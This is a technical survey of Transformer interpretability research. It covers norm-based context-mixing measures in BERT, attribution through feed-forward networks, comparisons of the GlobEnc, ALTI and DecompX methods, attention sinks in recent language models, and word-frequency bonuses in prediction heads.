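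$$\boldsymbol{c}_i = \sum_{j \neq i} N\!\left(\sum_h \alpha^h_{i,j} f^h(\boldsymbol{x}_j)\right), \qquad \boldsymbol{o}_i = N\!\left(\sum_h \alpha^h_{i,i} f^h(\boldsymbol{x}_i) + \boldsymbol{x}_i\right)$$

The context-mixing ratio compares the length of the context's part $\boldsymbol{c}_i$ with that of the token's own part $\boldsymbol{o}_i$:

$$r_i = \frac{\|\boldsymbol{c}_i\|}{\|\boldsymbol{c}_i\| + \|\boldsymbol{o}_i\|}$$

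A ratio of 0.5 means the context and the token itself contribute vectors of the same length. Contributions from different words can cancel out, because the researchers added the context vectors before measuring the length of the sum.

They computed the ratio on the same 992 Wikipedia sequences as in 2020, but with about 12 percent of the tokens masked, and compared it with four narrower measures. The table gives the means in percent for BERT-base and for RoBERTa-base, a model of nearly the same design that other researchers trained for longer on more text.

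| Parts included, and how | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, by weights | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Attention, by vector length | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Attention by weights, plus a residual connection assumed to count equally | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Attention and residual connection, by vector length | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| Attention, residual connection and normalization, by vector length | 18.8 | 16.2 |

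Measured by attention weights alone, 97.1 percent of a BERT token's new vector comes from other tokens, because only 2.9 percent of the token's attention weight is on itself. Including vector lengths in the measurement lowers the share from other tokens to 85.2 percent. One likely reason is that much of the weight goes to separator tokens, whose vectors are short.

The 48.6 percent comes from an assumption by Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema, who in 2020 included the residual connection by averaging the attention weights with a table in which every token attends only to itself. This halves the 97.1 percent regardless of the model's behavior. Measuring the old vector's actual length gives 22.3 percent, so the old vector is much longer than what attention adds to it. Normalization then lowers the ratio to 18.8 percent, apparently because its learned factors $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ shrink the entries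 in which attention's output is large more than those in which the old vector is large. At that ratio, the token's own part is about 4.3 times as long as the context's.

The ratio changes little with the random seed or the dataset. Kobayashi and colleagues tested 32 masked language models, including 25 copies of BERT-base that differ only in the seed. These copies averaged 17.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The original BERT-base stayed between 18.3 and 18.8 percent on four datasets whose texts averaged between 21 and 122 tokens. The ratio varied more with model size, from 14.9 percent in BERT-large, which has 24 layers, to 37.3 percent in BERT-tiny, which has only two layers in which to bring in context. The effect of normalization is less general, since in RoBERTa-large it lowered the ratio only from 19.8 to 19.7 percent.

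The researchers proposed two reasons why attention's output is so short. The first is that the value and output matrices shrink vectors. The researchers estimated that BERT-base's matrices shorten a random vector to 0.88 times its length, averaged over layers, assuming for simplicity that all heads in a layer use the same weights. The second reason is that heads often put large weights on tokens with short vectors, the pattern from 2020. The estimates for other models don't fit the first reason well. In RoBERTa-base the matrices lengthen a random vector by a factor of 1.30, yet its mixing ratio is lower than BERT-base's. Averaging must also shorten the output, because a weighted average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors are on average.

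The mixing ratio also varies between tokens. In the middle and later layers of BERT-base, it was 19 to 30 percent for the mask token and 15 to 20 percent overall. This fits the training task, because the model has to infer a masked word from its context but mostly needs to preserve a visible one. Common words also took in more context than rare ones. The correlation between a word's frequency rank and its mixing ratio was −0.84 without normalization and −0.54 with it. But this finding depends on the model. With normalization, the correlation was −0.71 in BERT-large, about zero in BERT-medium and positive in the three smaller BERTs, and it averaged only −0.36 across the 25 retrained copies of BERT-base.

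### Why a model can lose its attention patterns

Kobayashi and colleagues used the low ratio to explain an earlier finding. In 2019, two groups, led by Paul Michel and Olga Kovaleva, had reported that many heads in a trained Transformer could be removed, or forced to give every token the same weight, with almost no loss of performance and sometimes a gain. If attention supplies less than a fifth of a token's new vector, changing some of the heads alters only a small part of that vector, and the next layer receives nearly the same input as before. The finding would be odd if attention supplied nearly all of the vector, as the weights suggest.

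Suppose a token's own part has length 4 and the context's part has length 1, roughly the average in BERT-base. If the disabled heads accounted for half of the context part, disabling them changes a vector of length probably about 4 by only 0.5.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Giving every token equal weight keeps the context and removes only the model's ability to weight some words more than others, so much of the useful information may still get through. A short vector can also have a large effect if a later layer is sensitive to its direction. The researchers measured lengths and did not disable any heads themselves, so they did not test whether the heads with smaller contributions are the ones that can be removed with little harm.

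Context can still matter a good deal to the model as a whole when the ratio in each layer is low. If each of twelve layers kept 81 percent of a token's own content and these shares multiplied, only about 8 percent would be left at the end. The real figure must differ, because lengths do not combine like percentages and other tokens' vectors can return some of the content. Brunner and colleagues had found that one can still identify the original token quite well from its hidden state, most easily in the early layers. Kobayashi and colleagues took this as a sign that BERT mixes in context gradually.

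### Why the feed-forward network breaks the sum

The 2021 analysis did not cover the feed-forward network, which has about two-thirds of a layer's parameters. The network processes each token separately, but it can still affect contextualization, the process by which information from other tokens changes a token's vector. Attention has already mixed information from several tokens into each vector. By enlarging some directions and suppressing others, the network can lengthen the part of the vector that came from one token and shorten the part that came from another.

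To measure this, one has to follow the separate parts through the function $g$ between the network's two matrices. BERT and GPT-2 use a function named GELU:

$$g(s) = s\,\Phi(s)$$

$\Phi(s)$ is the probability that a number drawn from the standard normal distribution is below $s$. It is 0.5 when $s$ is zero, close to 1 when $s$ is large and close to 0 when $s$ is very negative.

A neuron's input might have two parts, 3 from token A and −1 from token B. The neuron applies $g$ to their sum, 2, and returns 1.95. Applying $g$ to each part separately gives 3.00 for A and −0.16 for B, which total 2.84. The separate results don't add up to the neuron's output, so they cannot serve as contributions to it. Normalization had a similar problem, but dividing each part by the same known number solved it.

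### Integrated gradients restore it

Kobayashi and colleagues solved the problem with integrated gradients, a method that Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017. The method moves all inputs in a straight line from a baseline to their actual values. It averages each input's gradient along this path and multiplies the average by the change in that input. The contributions always add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output, a property called completeness. Kobayashi and colleagues set the baseline to zero, and since $g(0) = 0$, the contributions add up to the neuron's output.

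They computed the averages numerically with a software library, but for a single neuron the integral has a simple solution. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the parts of the neuron's input and $s$ their sum. At a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline, the input is $ts$, and the gradient with respect to any part is $g'(ts)$. The contribution of part $x_j$ is therefore

$$c_j = x_j \int_0^1 g'(ts)\,dt = x_j\,\frac{g(s) - g(0)}{s} = x_j\,\frac{g(s)}{s}$$

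The integral is the average slope of $g$ between 0 and $s$, which equals the total rise divided by the distance. (When $s$ is zero, the average slope is $g'(0)$.) Adding up the contributions gives back the output:

$$\sum_j c_j = \frac{g(s)}{s}\sum_j x_j = g(s)$$

In the example with 3 and −1, the factor $g(s)/s$ is 1.95/2, or about 0.98. Token A gets 2.93 and token B gets −0.98, which add up to 1.95. If the parts were 1 and −3 instead, the sum would be −2 and the factor only 0.02, so the contributions would shrink to 0.02 and −0.07.

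For GELU, the factor $g(s)/s$ is $\Phi(s)$, a number between 0 and 1 that is the same for every part. A neuron therefore scales all its parts equally and cannot favor one token over another by itself. The feed-forward network can do so only because it has thousands of neurons with different scaling factors. Suppose token A contributes 2 to the first of two neurons only, and token B contributes 2 to the second only. If the second neuron also has a constant of −5, its total is −3 and it lets through almost none of B's part. A's part passes nearly unchanged, so A now counts for much more than B, although they contributed equally before. The constants are also parts of the input, but their share of the output is not assigned to any token.

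The second matrix, which comes after the neurons, is linear, so it can be applied to each part separately. The second residual connection and the second normalization follow the rules from 2021. The layer's output is then a sum of one vector per input token, plus a constant.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, also add up to the output, but they divide it differently. A part's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the output across every possible order of adding the parts. In the example with 3 and −1, A gets 2.55 and B gets −0.60. Kobayashi and colleagues got similar overall results with Shapley values and integrated gradients on ten short texts in BERT-tiny. They could not use Shapley values more widely because one 15-token text took over 15 minutes, compared with less than a second for integrated gradients.

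The attribution also depends on the baseline. Suppose that A normally contributes 1 to the neuron and B normally contributes −1, and that we use these values as the baseline instead of zero. The baseline output is still $g(0) = 0$, but A now gets all of the 1.95 and B gets nothing, because B's contribution equals its baseline value. Both baselines are valid. Zero is suited to finding which parts make up the vector, which is the aim of the norm-based method, while typical values are suited to finding what is unusual about this text. The researchers used only zero, so their results don't show how much the findings depend on that choice.

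### How much the feed-forward network changes

The 2024 version covers 13 models. Eleven are masked language models: six sizes of BERT, three retrained copies of BERT-base and two sizes of RoBERTa. The other two are causal language models, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and Meta's OPT with 125 million. The input texts are the 992 Wikipedia sequences and 872 sentences from movie reviews.

For each text and layer, Kobayashi and colleagues computed attention maps, tables whose cell $(i, j)$ holds the length of token $j$'s contribution to token $i$'s vector. They compared the map just before a component with the map just after it by calculating the Spearman correlation $\rho$ between their cells. The contextualization change is $1 - \rho$, which is zero if the component doesn't change the ranking of all contributions.

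Averaged over layers, the feed-forward network's change was 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. The normalization's was larger, at 0.27 and 0.38. The 2023 version reported a correlation of 0.48 between BERT's attention weights and its norm-based attention map, which corresponds to a change of 0.52. Including the feed-forward network therefore changed the map less than replacing weights with norms did. The network's effect varied widely between layers. In BERT-base, it was largest in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11, with a change of 0.60 in layer 10. In GPT-2, it was concentrated in the early layers. The researchers left the reason for this difference open.

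The score is limited because it gives reordering among small contributions as much weight as reordering among the few large ones. A text of 122 tokens gives a map with nearly 15,000 cells, most of which must describe very small contributions, so a change of 0.21 could matter a lot or a little to what the model does.

### Which pairs of words it strengthens

To find out what the network changes, Kobayashi and colleagues scaled the maps from before and after it to make them comparable, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the difference for each pair of vocabulary entries. The pairs with the largest increases are mostly easy to recognize:

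| Model | Earlier layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | "soap" and "opera", "week" and "night" (from "weeknight"), "toys" and "hop" (from "toyshop") | "she" and "teacher", "highway" and another "highway" |
| GPT-2 | "stud" and "ies", "begin" and "ning", "rather" and "than" | "density" and "14", "daring" and "has" |

In the middle layers of BERT, the lists also include the pairs ("charged", "with") and ("Colin", "Fleming"). One of the researchers sorted the top 50 pairs of each layer into seven categories, such as pieces of one word, compound nouns, common expressions and names. Pieces of one word were especially common in the early layers, and the mix of categories differed from that of randomly chosen pairs and of randomly chosen neighbors. Only one person sorted the pairs, so it is unknown how often a second person would have chosen other categories. The late layers of GPT-2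 are much harder to interpret than the examples from the early ones suggest.

The 2023 version includes a test that doesn't depend on such judgment, though only for BERT-base. Kobayashi and colleagues compared pairs of pieces from the same word with other pairs that were equally far apart, so that closeness could not explain a difference. The feed-forward network strengthened pairs from the same word significantly more in layers 3 to 7 and 9 to 11. They did the same for names in 1,000 news sentences that annotators had already labeled for another purpose, and found a significant difference in layers 3 to 11. These comparisons are better evidence than the lists of top pairs because they include all pairs of the relevant kind, not just the most striking ones.

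A simpler explanation would be that the network strengthens any two words that often occur together. The researchers therefore computed each pair's pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a, b) = \log\frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

The correlation between co-occurrence and the increase in BERT-base was only 0.06 to 0.14, depending on the layer, so co-occurrence explains very little across all pairs. It could still matter for the pairs at the top of the lists, since words like "soap" and "opera" occur together far more often than by chance. The researchers also counted co-occurrence within articles, sentences or stretches of 512 tokens, so their counts are a poor measure of whether two tokens typically appear next to each other.

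### Later steps undo most of the change

Two components cancel much of this effect by the end of the layer. When Kobayashi and colleagues compared the map from before the feed-forward network with the maps after each later step, the difference rose and then fell.

The residual connection adds back the vector that entered the network. In most layers this vector is more than twice as long as the network's output, so the sum largely keeps the input's proportions. The main exceptions are layers 10 and 11 of BERT and the early layers of GPT-2, which are among the layers where the network changes the map most.

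The normalization acts on a few particular dimensions, out of the 768 positions in a vector. The feed-forward network's output has extremely large values in some of them, and the normalization's factors $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ tend to be small there. In the layers where the network has a large effect, the correlation between the factor and the average size of the output was between −0.45 and −0.78 in BERT-base and between −0.22 and −0.59 in GPT-2. It was much weaker in the two RoBERTa models, between −0.28 and 0.01, though the researchers found stronger relationships in those models when they compared ranks instead of values.

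A few outlier dimensions can dominate a vector's length. If a vector has 767 entries of 0.1 and one entry of 10, its length is about 10.4, but without the large entry it would be only 2.8. A token whose part is large in that dimension then seems to contribute a lot, but this contribution mostly disappears once the normalization multiplies the dimension by a small factor.

To test this account, the researchers recalculated the lengths without the seven of 768 dimensions (1 percent) that have the smallest normalization factors. Without them, the feed-forward network's average change was only 0.09 in BERT, compared with 0.21 before, and GPT-2's dropped to 0.02 from 0.15. More than half of the effect in BERT and nearly all of it in GPT-2 depends on seven dimensions that the normalization then shrinks.

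This is strong evidence about where the measured change comes from. It does not show that the model could do without these dimensions, because the researchers left them out of the measurement but kept them in the running model. They suggested that the outliers may be "flags" for possible changes that the normalization usually rejects, but this remains a guess.

GPT-2 normalizes before each block, so Kobayashi and colleagues used the first normalization of the next layer for this comparison. In GPT-2, the cancellation therefore shrinks the values that the next attention block receives but leaves the outliers in the hidden state, where later blocks with different normalization factors could still use them.

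### Is the layer redundant?

The 2023 version compares two attention maps for each layer of BERT-base, one taken after attention and the first residual connection and the other at the end of the layer. Their correlation, averaged over layers, is 0.99, so the first normalization, the feed-forward network, the second residual connection and the second normalization together barely change the map. Kobayashi and colleagues took this as a sign that the layer's processing may be redundant.

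The correlation doesn't justify removing the feed-forward network from the analysis. An attention map records the length of each token's contribution but not its content. The network could change the direction of every contribution, or add information from its own parameters, without changing the ranking of the lengths. Other researchers had found evidence that feed-forward networks store knowledge such as facts about named people and places, and the 2023 version acknowledges that the network's main role may be something other than contextualization. The correlation also compares only ranks. If the later steps halved the contributions of all other tokens while each token's own contribution stayed the largest, the ranking could stay nearly the same even though the context-mixing ratio fell.

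Some of the network's effect remains at the end of the layer. "Soap" and "opera" are still among the ten most strengthened pairs in layer 1, as are "she" and "teacher" in layer 9. The cancellation may not affect the pairs that the network strengthens most.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to current systems. The largest models in the experiments have a few hundred million parameters, and the detailed analysis of word pairs covers only BERT-base and GPT-2. Kobayashi and colleagues wrote that their method would require a lot of computation for models with billions of parameters. The formula $x_j\,g(s)/s$ removes the numerical integration, but a program must still carry a separate vector for every pair of tokens through the thousands of neurons in each layer. Many recent models also use gated feed-forward networks, in which each neuron multiplies two sums. Integrated gradients can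 also divide such a product among its inputs, but the formula no longer applies.

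## How the norm measure fared in tests, and attention sinks

The norm-based method splits a vector into parts that add up exactly, but the longest part may not be the one that most affects the model's output. From 2022 on, researchers outside Japan tested how well vector lengths predict which words a model's decision depends on. Lengths mostly did better than attention weights, but the most successful methods used the decomposition without the lengths.

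### What a length leaves out

Suppose two tokens contribute the vectors (1, 5) and (2, −5). Their lengths are almost equal, at 5.1 and 5.4, but their second components cancel when the vectors are added. The sum is (3, 0), and the second token supplied twice as much of it as the first. An attention map with one length per cell does not show the cancellation or the unequal contributions.

A vector's length also describes only one point in the network. A later layer may be sensitive to one direction and not to another, so a long vector can have no effect on the output while a short one determines it. And by layer 6, say, each hidden state contains information from many tokens, so a large contribution from the position of "bank" may come partly from other words.

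The length of a token's term also doesn't predict what the model would do without that token. Removing the term from a head's sum would move the output by exactly the term's length if everything else stayed fixed, but in a real model, deleting a token changes the other terms too. For example, if a head has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deleting the first token raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. The model's decision may not change at all if another word carries the same information, as in "a dull, boring film".

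### Three tests on text classifiers

Researchers usually test an attribution method by deleting the words it ranks highest and measuring how far the probability of the model's original answer falls. This test requires a ranking for the whole model, but norms describe only one layer. Most researchers combined the layers with attention rollout, a method Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020 that multiplies the layers' tables. If a position in layer 2 gets 40 percent of its content from a second position, and that position got 30 percent of its content from the word "dull" in layer 1, this path adds 12 percentage points to the share of "dull".

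Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, stayed closest to the original measure. They kept vector lengths, added the layer's second residual connection and second normalization, left out the feed-forward network, and combined the layers with rollout. They tested each measure by comparing its ranking of words with one based on gradients, rather than by deleting words, using a BERT model trained to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. The average rank correlation was −0.11 for attention weights, 0.44 for the 2020 norms, 0.73 for those norms with the first residual connection added, and 0.77 for GlobEnc. But the full 2021 measure, which also includes the first normalization, scored −0.21. Two other datasets showed the same pattern.

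The fall from 0.73 to −0.21 is odd, because including more of the model should not make a measure worse. It probably happens because the two normalizations in a BERT layer have extreme factors that offset each other. Kobayashi and colleagues credit this finding to the GlobEnc paper. A measurement taken between the two normalizations gives a lot of weight to dimensions that the second one then shrinks. The 2021 context-mixing ratios come from that same point, so the effect attributed to normalization may not last until the end of the layer.

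Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, argued that length was the wrong thing to measure. The contributed vectors point in very different directions, and a few outlier dimensions can dominate their lengths. Their method, ALTI, uses the vectors from the 2021 decomposition but measures how close each one is to the block's output:

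$$c_{i,j} \propto \max\left(0,\; \|\boldsymbol{y}_i\|_1 - \|\boldsymbol{y}_i - \boldsymbol{t}_{i,j}\|_1\right)$$

Here $\boldsymbol{t}_{i,j}$ is token $j$'s part of the output $\boldsymbol{y}_i$, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. If a third token adds (3, 0) to the two vectors above, the output is (6, 0). The third token ranks last by length, but ALTI gives it the entire contribution because the other two vectors are too far from the output. ALTI overcorrects here, since the first two tokens together supply half of the output.

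Ferrando and colleagues deleted up to 50 percent of the tokens, highest-ranked first, and averaged the fall in probability. With BERT on movie reviews, the average fall was 0.074 for attention weights, 0.134 for norms, 0.223 for integrated gradients (applied here to the whole model) and 0.317 for ALTI. On all four datasets tested with BERT, norms did better than weights but worse than integrated gradients. A variant of ALTI with ordinary Euclidean distance still scored 0.300. This variant uses the same vectors and rollout as the norms, so most of ALTI's advantage over them comes from taking direction into account.

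A year later, *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) did away with rollout. It carries a separate vector for each input token through all the layers, including the feed-forward networks, and then through the classifier, instead of reducing each contribution to a single number in every layer. Each token ends up with a positive or negative score for each possible answer, and the tokens' scores add up to the model's score for that answer. A vector's length is never negative, so it can't separate words that support an answer from words that count against it. In their test, they replaced tokens with the mask token rather than deleting them, because BERT was trained with masks. When they kept only the 10 percent of tokens that DecompX ranked highest, accuracy fell by 2.64 percent from 92.89 percent. With the next-best gradient method, it fell by 15.6 percent.

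The table gives results for BERT on movie reviews. The columns come from the GlobEnc, ALTI and DecompX papers, in that order. Figures are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Correlation with gradients | Fall in probability after deletion | Fall in probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, with an assumed residual connection | −0.24 | 0.074 | – |
| Norms, 2021 version | −0.21 | 0.134 | – |
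| GlobEnc | 0.77 | 0.174 | 0.307 |
| Integrated gradients | – | 0.223 | 0.340 |
| ALTI | – | 0.317 | 0.416 |
| DecompX | – | – | 0.627 |

GlobEnc agrees well with gradients but does worse than integrated gradients in both of the other tests. Agreement with gradients is a weak standard because it can't be used to show that a method is better than gradients. The ranking of the methods below DecompX depends on the dataset. On a dataset of sentence pairs where the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other, integrated gradients scored 0.579 in the masking test and ALTI scored 0.515, while DecompX still led with 0.703.

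Much of DecompX's advantage comes from including parts of the model that a layer-by-layer measure leaves out. Leaving the classifier out of the calculation hurt its results more than leaving out the feed-forward networks or the constants. A low score for norms is therefore weak evidence about whether they describe a single layer correctly, which is what Kobayashi and colleagues designed them for in 2020. It does show that one can't read a norm-based attention map as an explanation of a decision. All three papers tested classifiers of about BERT's size, and Modarressi and colleagues wrote that they lacked the resources to evaluate even GPT-2.

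In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), Hosein Mohebbi and colleagues used a method called Value Zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero within a layer, runs the rest of the layer, and measures how much the direction of the other tokens' new vectors changes. This takes the feed-forward network into account but requires an extra run for each token. They reported better results than with norms and other measures in several tests. Modarressi and colleagues objected that the whole-model comparison by Mohebbi's team still relied on rollout. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) later applied both norms and Value Zeroing to speech models.

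### DecompX and integrated gradients share one rule

Kobayashi and colleagues described DecompX's treatment of the activation function as a "coarse linear approximation" and their own as free of approximation. But the two rules are identical. DecompX draws a straight line from zero through the neuron's actual input and output, $s$ and $g(s)$, and multiplies each part of the input by the slope of that line:

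$$\theta = \frac{g(s)}{s}, \qquad c_j = \theta\, x_j = x_j\,\frac{g(s)}{s}$$

This is exactly the share that integrated gradients assign with a baseline of zero.

Modarressi and colleagues themselves called the line an approximation, which may have started the misunderstanding. The line differs from the activation function almost everywhere, but the calculation uses it only at $s$, where the two are equal. Both methods are therefore exact in that the parts add up to the output, and both depend on the choice of zero as the starting point. DecompX is slightly more precise in practice because it needs no numerical integration.

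The two methods can give different contributions for the same layer because they handle the constants differently, not because of the activation function. DecompX divides the constants among the tokens, giving more to tokens whose vectors are long and lie along the same line as the constant, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues keep the constants separate.

### From separators to attention sinks

In BERT, the token with a large attention weight and a short vector was usually the separator. In current causal models it is usually the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) counted the heads that give a position an average attention weight above 0.3. In three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, at least 93 percent of heads did so for the first token.

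The value vectors follow the old pattern too. According to the overview in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), a sink's value vector is near zero, and its key works like a fixed bias in the attention scores. Sinks also tend to have massive activations, which are a few extremely large entries in the hidden state. These can make it harder to store a model's numbers with fewer bits. If 256 levels cover the range from −1,000 to 1,000, they are almost 8 apart, and an ordinary entry of 1 is rounded to zero.

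The same 2026 paper shows that attention weights can still be misleading in vision-language models, which process images and text together. Image tokens can also become sinks, and earlier researchers had treated the attention on them as misplaced. In models with full attention, removing such a sink shifted its weight to the text sink rather than to the relevant part of the image, and the answers stayed nearly the same. But the attention map changed considerably, which matters for programs that use it to crop images or discard tokens.

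### What sinks are for

The most common explanation for attention sinks is still close to the 2020 "trash can" account, in which a head with nothing to contribute puts its weight on a harmless token. In 2023, Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues linked this to large activations. To leave a token's vector unchanged, a head needs attention weights of almost exactly zero on the other tokens, so training pushes the softmax inputs to ever larger values.

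*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves part of the account for a task in which the model has to output the average of all preceding token vectors when a trigger token appears, and zero otherwise. Softmax attention needs a sink to do this, but attention whose weights don't have to add up to 1 does not. Trained models behaved as predicted. The task is simple and artificial, but the result is good evidence that requiring the weights to add up to 1 is a cause of sinks.

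Some developers have since changed the design, as Kobayashi and colleagues suggested in 2020. Kiya and colleagues name Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and OpenAI's gpt-oss as recent models that reflect the effort to reduce sinks and massive activations.

In 2025, Federico Barbero and colleagues proposed that sinks serve a somewhat different purpose. Each layer averages information across tokens, which could make the tokens' vectors too similar after many layers, and sinks slow this down. The two explanations are compatible, since a head that adds nothing to a token's vector also doesn't mix in information from other tokens.

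*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) describes how the geometry of queries and keys can keep a head inactive by default, so that it responds only to a good match. The queries and the ordinary keys lie on opposite sides of the origin, so their products are mostly negative. The sink's key lies near the origin, so its score is close to zero and higher than the others. Suppose a text has 100 ordinary tokens with scores of −5 and a sink with a score of 0. The sink then gets about 60 percent of the attention. If one ordinary token matches the query and scores 2 instead, that token gets 82 percent and the sink's share drops to 11 percent.

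### Why the first token, and whether RoPE is to blame

This doesn't explain why the sink forms at the first token. One candidate is rotary position embedding (RoPE), the most common way of encoding word order in recent open models. Instead of adding a position vector to each token, RoPE groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. With $\boldsymbol{R}_i$ for the rotation at position $i$, the score depends only on the distance between the tokens:

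$$\left(\boldsymbol{q}\boldsymbol{R}_i\right)\left(\boldsymbol{k}\boldsymbol{R}_j\right)^\top = \boldsymbol{q}\,\boldsymbol{R}_{i-j}\,\boldsymbol{k}^\top$$

*What are you sinking?* (2025) attributes sinks in such models to the first token's lack of rotation, which gives it an advantage over the others. Ruscio (2025) summarized the argument in slides for NeurIPS, saying that softmax tends to concentrate attention on a few tokens and that the unrotated token is a stable target.

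The first token's missing rotation cannot by itself explain the sink. Adding 100 to every position number would rotate the first token like any other, but all the distances, and therefore all the scores, would stay the same. The first token's distance from the other tokens could still matter. GPT-2 also has sinks, although it uses learned position vectors instead of RoPE. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces them to an interaction between a constant in the queries, the first feed-forward network's effect on the position vector, and the key matrix. Other models that lack any one of these parts still develop sinks, so sinks can probably arise in several ways.

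RoPE does affect whether a sink keeps working. According to *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, when a text is longer than the training texts, the rotations scatter the queries and keys until they overlap. Many ordinary scores then become positive, the sink loses the attention it was receiving, and the heads pass on information from the wrong tokens.

### Making a sink at the sixteenth token

Kiya and colleagues tested the explanations by intervention. They pointed out that the first token is special in three ways: it is usually a beginning-of-text marker, it has the first position number, and in a causal model it can attend only to itself. Seven of the paper's nine authors, including Kobayashi, list Tohoku University as an affiliation.

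They first swapped the marker with the sixteenth token in 100 Wikipedia passages of 64 tokens. In Llama-2 7B, 76 percent of heads then had a sink at the marker's new position, but 92 percent still had one at the first token, whatever word was there. In Mistral 7B the figures were 64 and 17 percent, so its sinks depend much more on the marker.

To test the other two properties, they left out the marker. In one experiment, they gave the first token's key the rotation of a random later position. In the other, they forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself in every layer. The table shows the percentage of heads with a sink at the token in question.

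| Model | First token, unchanged | First token, other rotation | 16th token, unchanged | 16th token, attending only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 93 | 93 | 1 | 84 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 92 | 91 | 0 | 74 |
| Qwen2 7B | 82 | 79 | 0 | 51 |
| Pythia 1B | 73 | 75 | 0 | 47 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 15 | 4 | 15 |

Changing the rotation made almost no difference. Forcing self-attention created a sink in four of the five models and a weak one in Mistral. Mistral hardly has a sink at the first token without the marker, so there is little to explain in that model. Forcing self-attention in only the first three layers produced at least 90 percent of the full effect, and forcing it in the middle or late layers produced almost none.

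The two experiments are less independent than they look. RoPE rotates queries and keys but not values, so a token that attends only to itself in every layer goes through the same hidden states as it would at the start of a text. The intervention in effect puts a second starting token in the middle of the passage, and only its rotation differs. If rotation doesn't matter, this second token has to attract attention too. When Kiya and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5, only about 1 percent of heads in the two Llama models still had a sink at the sixteenth token, which is consistent with two nearly identical sinks sharing the weight.

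This leaves open which consequence of self-attention matters. Kiya and colleagues suggest that it is "Value-non-mixing", meaning that the first token's attention output is a single value vector, while every other token gets an average of several. Averaging could shorten the output considerably, since the average of 16 unrelated vectors of equal length is only a quarter as long as each of them. However, they left measuring how similar the value vectors are to future work.

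They tested the idea with texts that repeat one word, such as "home home home". All value vectors are then the same, so averaging them changes nothing. In Llama-3.2, massive activations appeared at every position. The formulas make this result inevitable, because every token has the same hidden state as the first. A more informative result was that a single different word, such as "cat" in third place, confined the massive activations to the tokens before it. The pattern was clear in the Llama models and Qwen2, weaker in Mistral, and barely present in Pythia, where at most 0.6 percent of heads had a sink at the first token.

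The paper's title is thus broadly right about the first token, though the experiment changed only the rotation of one key in models already trained with RoPE. Massive activations and sinks usually occur together, but when every word was the same, the massive activations were there and no head had a sink at the first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) likewise concluded in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that the two coincide largely because of the design of modern Transformers.

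Sinks elsewhere in a text may need another explanation. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports weaker sinks across 11 model families that form only in the middle layers. Certain feed-forward networks in those layers turn a token's vector toward the main sink's direction. Tokens with longer resulting vectors attract more attention and remain sinks for more layers. Kiya and colleagues found that forced self-attention in the middle layers created almost no sink, so these secondary sinks probably arise differently.

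## What can be read from a model's weights alone

The measurements described so far all require an input text, because attention weights and activations exist only while a model is running. The parameters are the same for every text, so if researchers can work out from them what a component does, the result holds for all inputs, and nobody has to choose examples to test. How well this works depends on how much the component's behavior varies with the input.

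### A fixed score for every word

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, studied a part of the model that doesn't depend on the text at all. In GPT-2's prediction head, the score of a vocabulary entry $v$ with the vector $\boldsymbol{w}_v$ has two parts, one from the last hidden state $\boldsymbol{x}$ and one from the constant $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ in layer normalization:

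$$\mathrm{score}(v) = \left(\frac{\boldsymbol{x} - m(\boldsymbol{x})}{s(\boldsymbol{x})} \odot \boldsymbol{\gamma}\right)\boldsymbol{w}_v^\top + \boldsymbol{\beta}\,\boldsymbol{w}_v^\top$$

The second part gives each word a fixed bonus or penalty. If the bonus for "the" is 2 higher than for "zebra", softmax multiplies the odds of "the" over "zebra" by $e^2$, or about 7.4, in every context.

Kobayashi and colleagues found that words that are frequent in the training data tend to have larger bonuses. To measure the effect, they ran 5,000 sequences through each model with and without $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ and averaged the predictions. They then computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each average and the word frequencies in the training data, which is zero if the two distributions are identical.

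| Model | Rank correlation of bonus and frequency | Divergence with $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ | Divergence without $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| BERT-large | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 xl | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Without $\boldsymbol{\beta}$, every model gives rare words too much probability and common words too little. But the correlation is a poor guide to the size of the effect. It is nearly as high in GPT-2 xl as in GPT-2 small, yet removing $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ barely changes the larger model's predictions. A rank correlation shows only that the bonuses are in the right order, so measuring their effect required running the model.

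BERT also has a separate constant for each vocabulary entry. Removing these constants raised the divergence only to 0.23, although they seem like the natural place to store word frequency.

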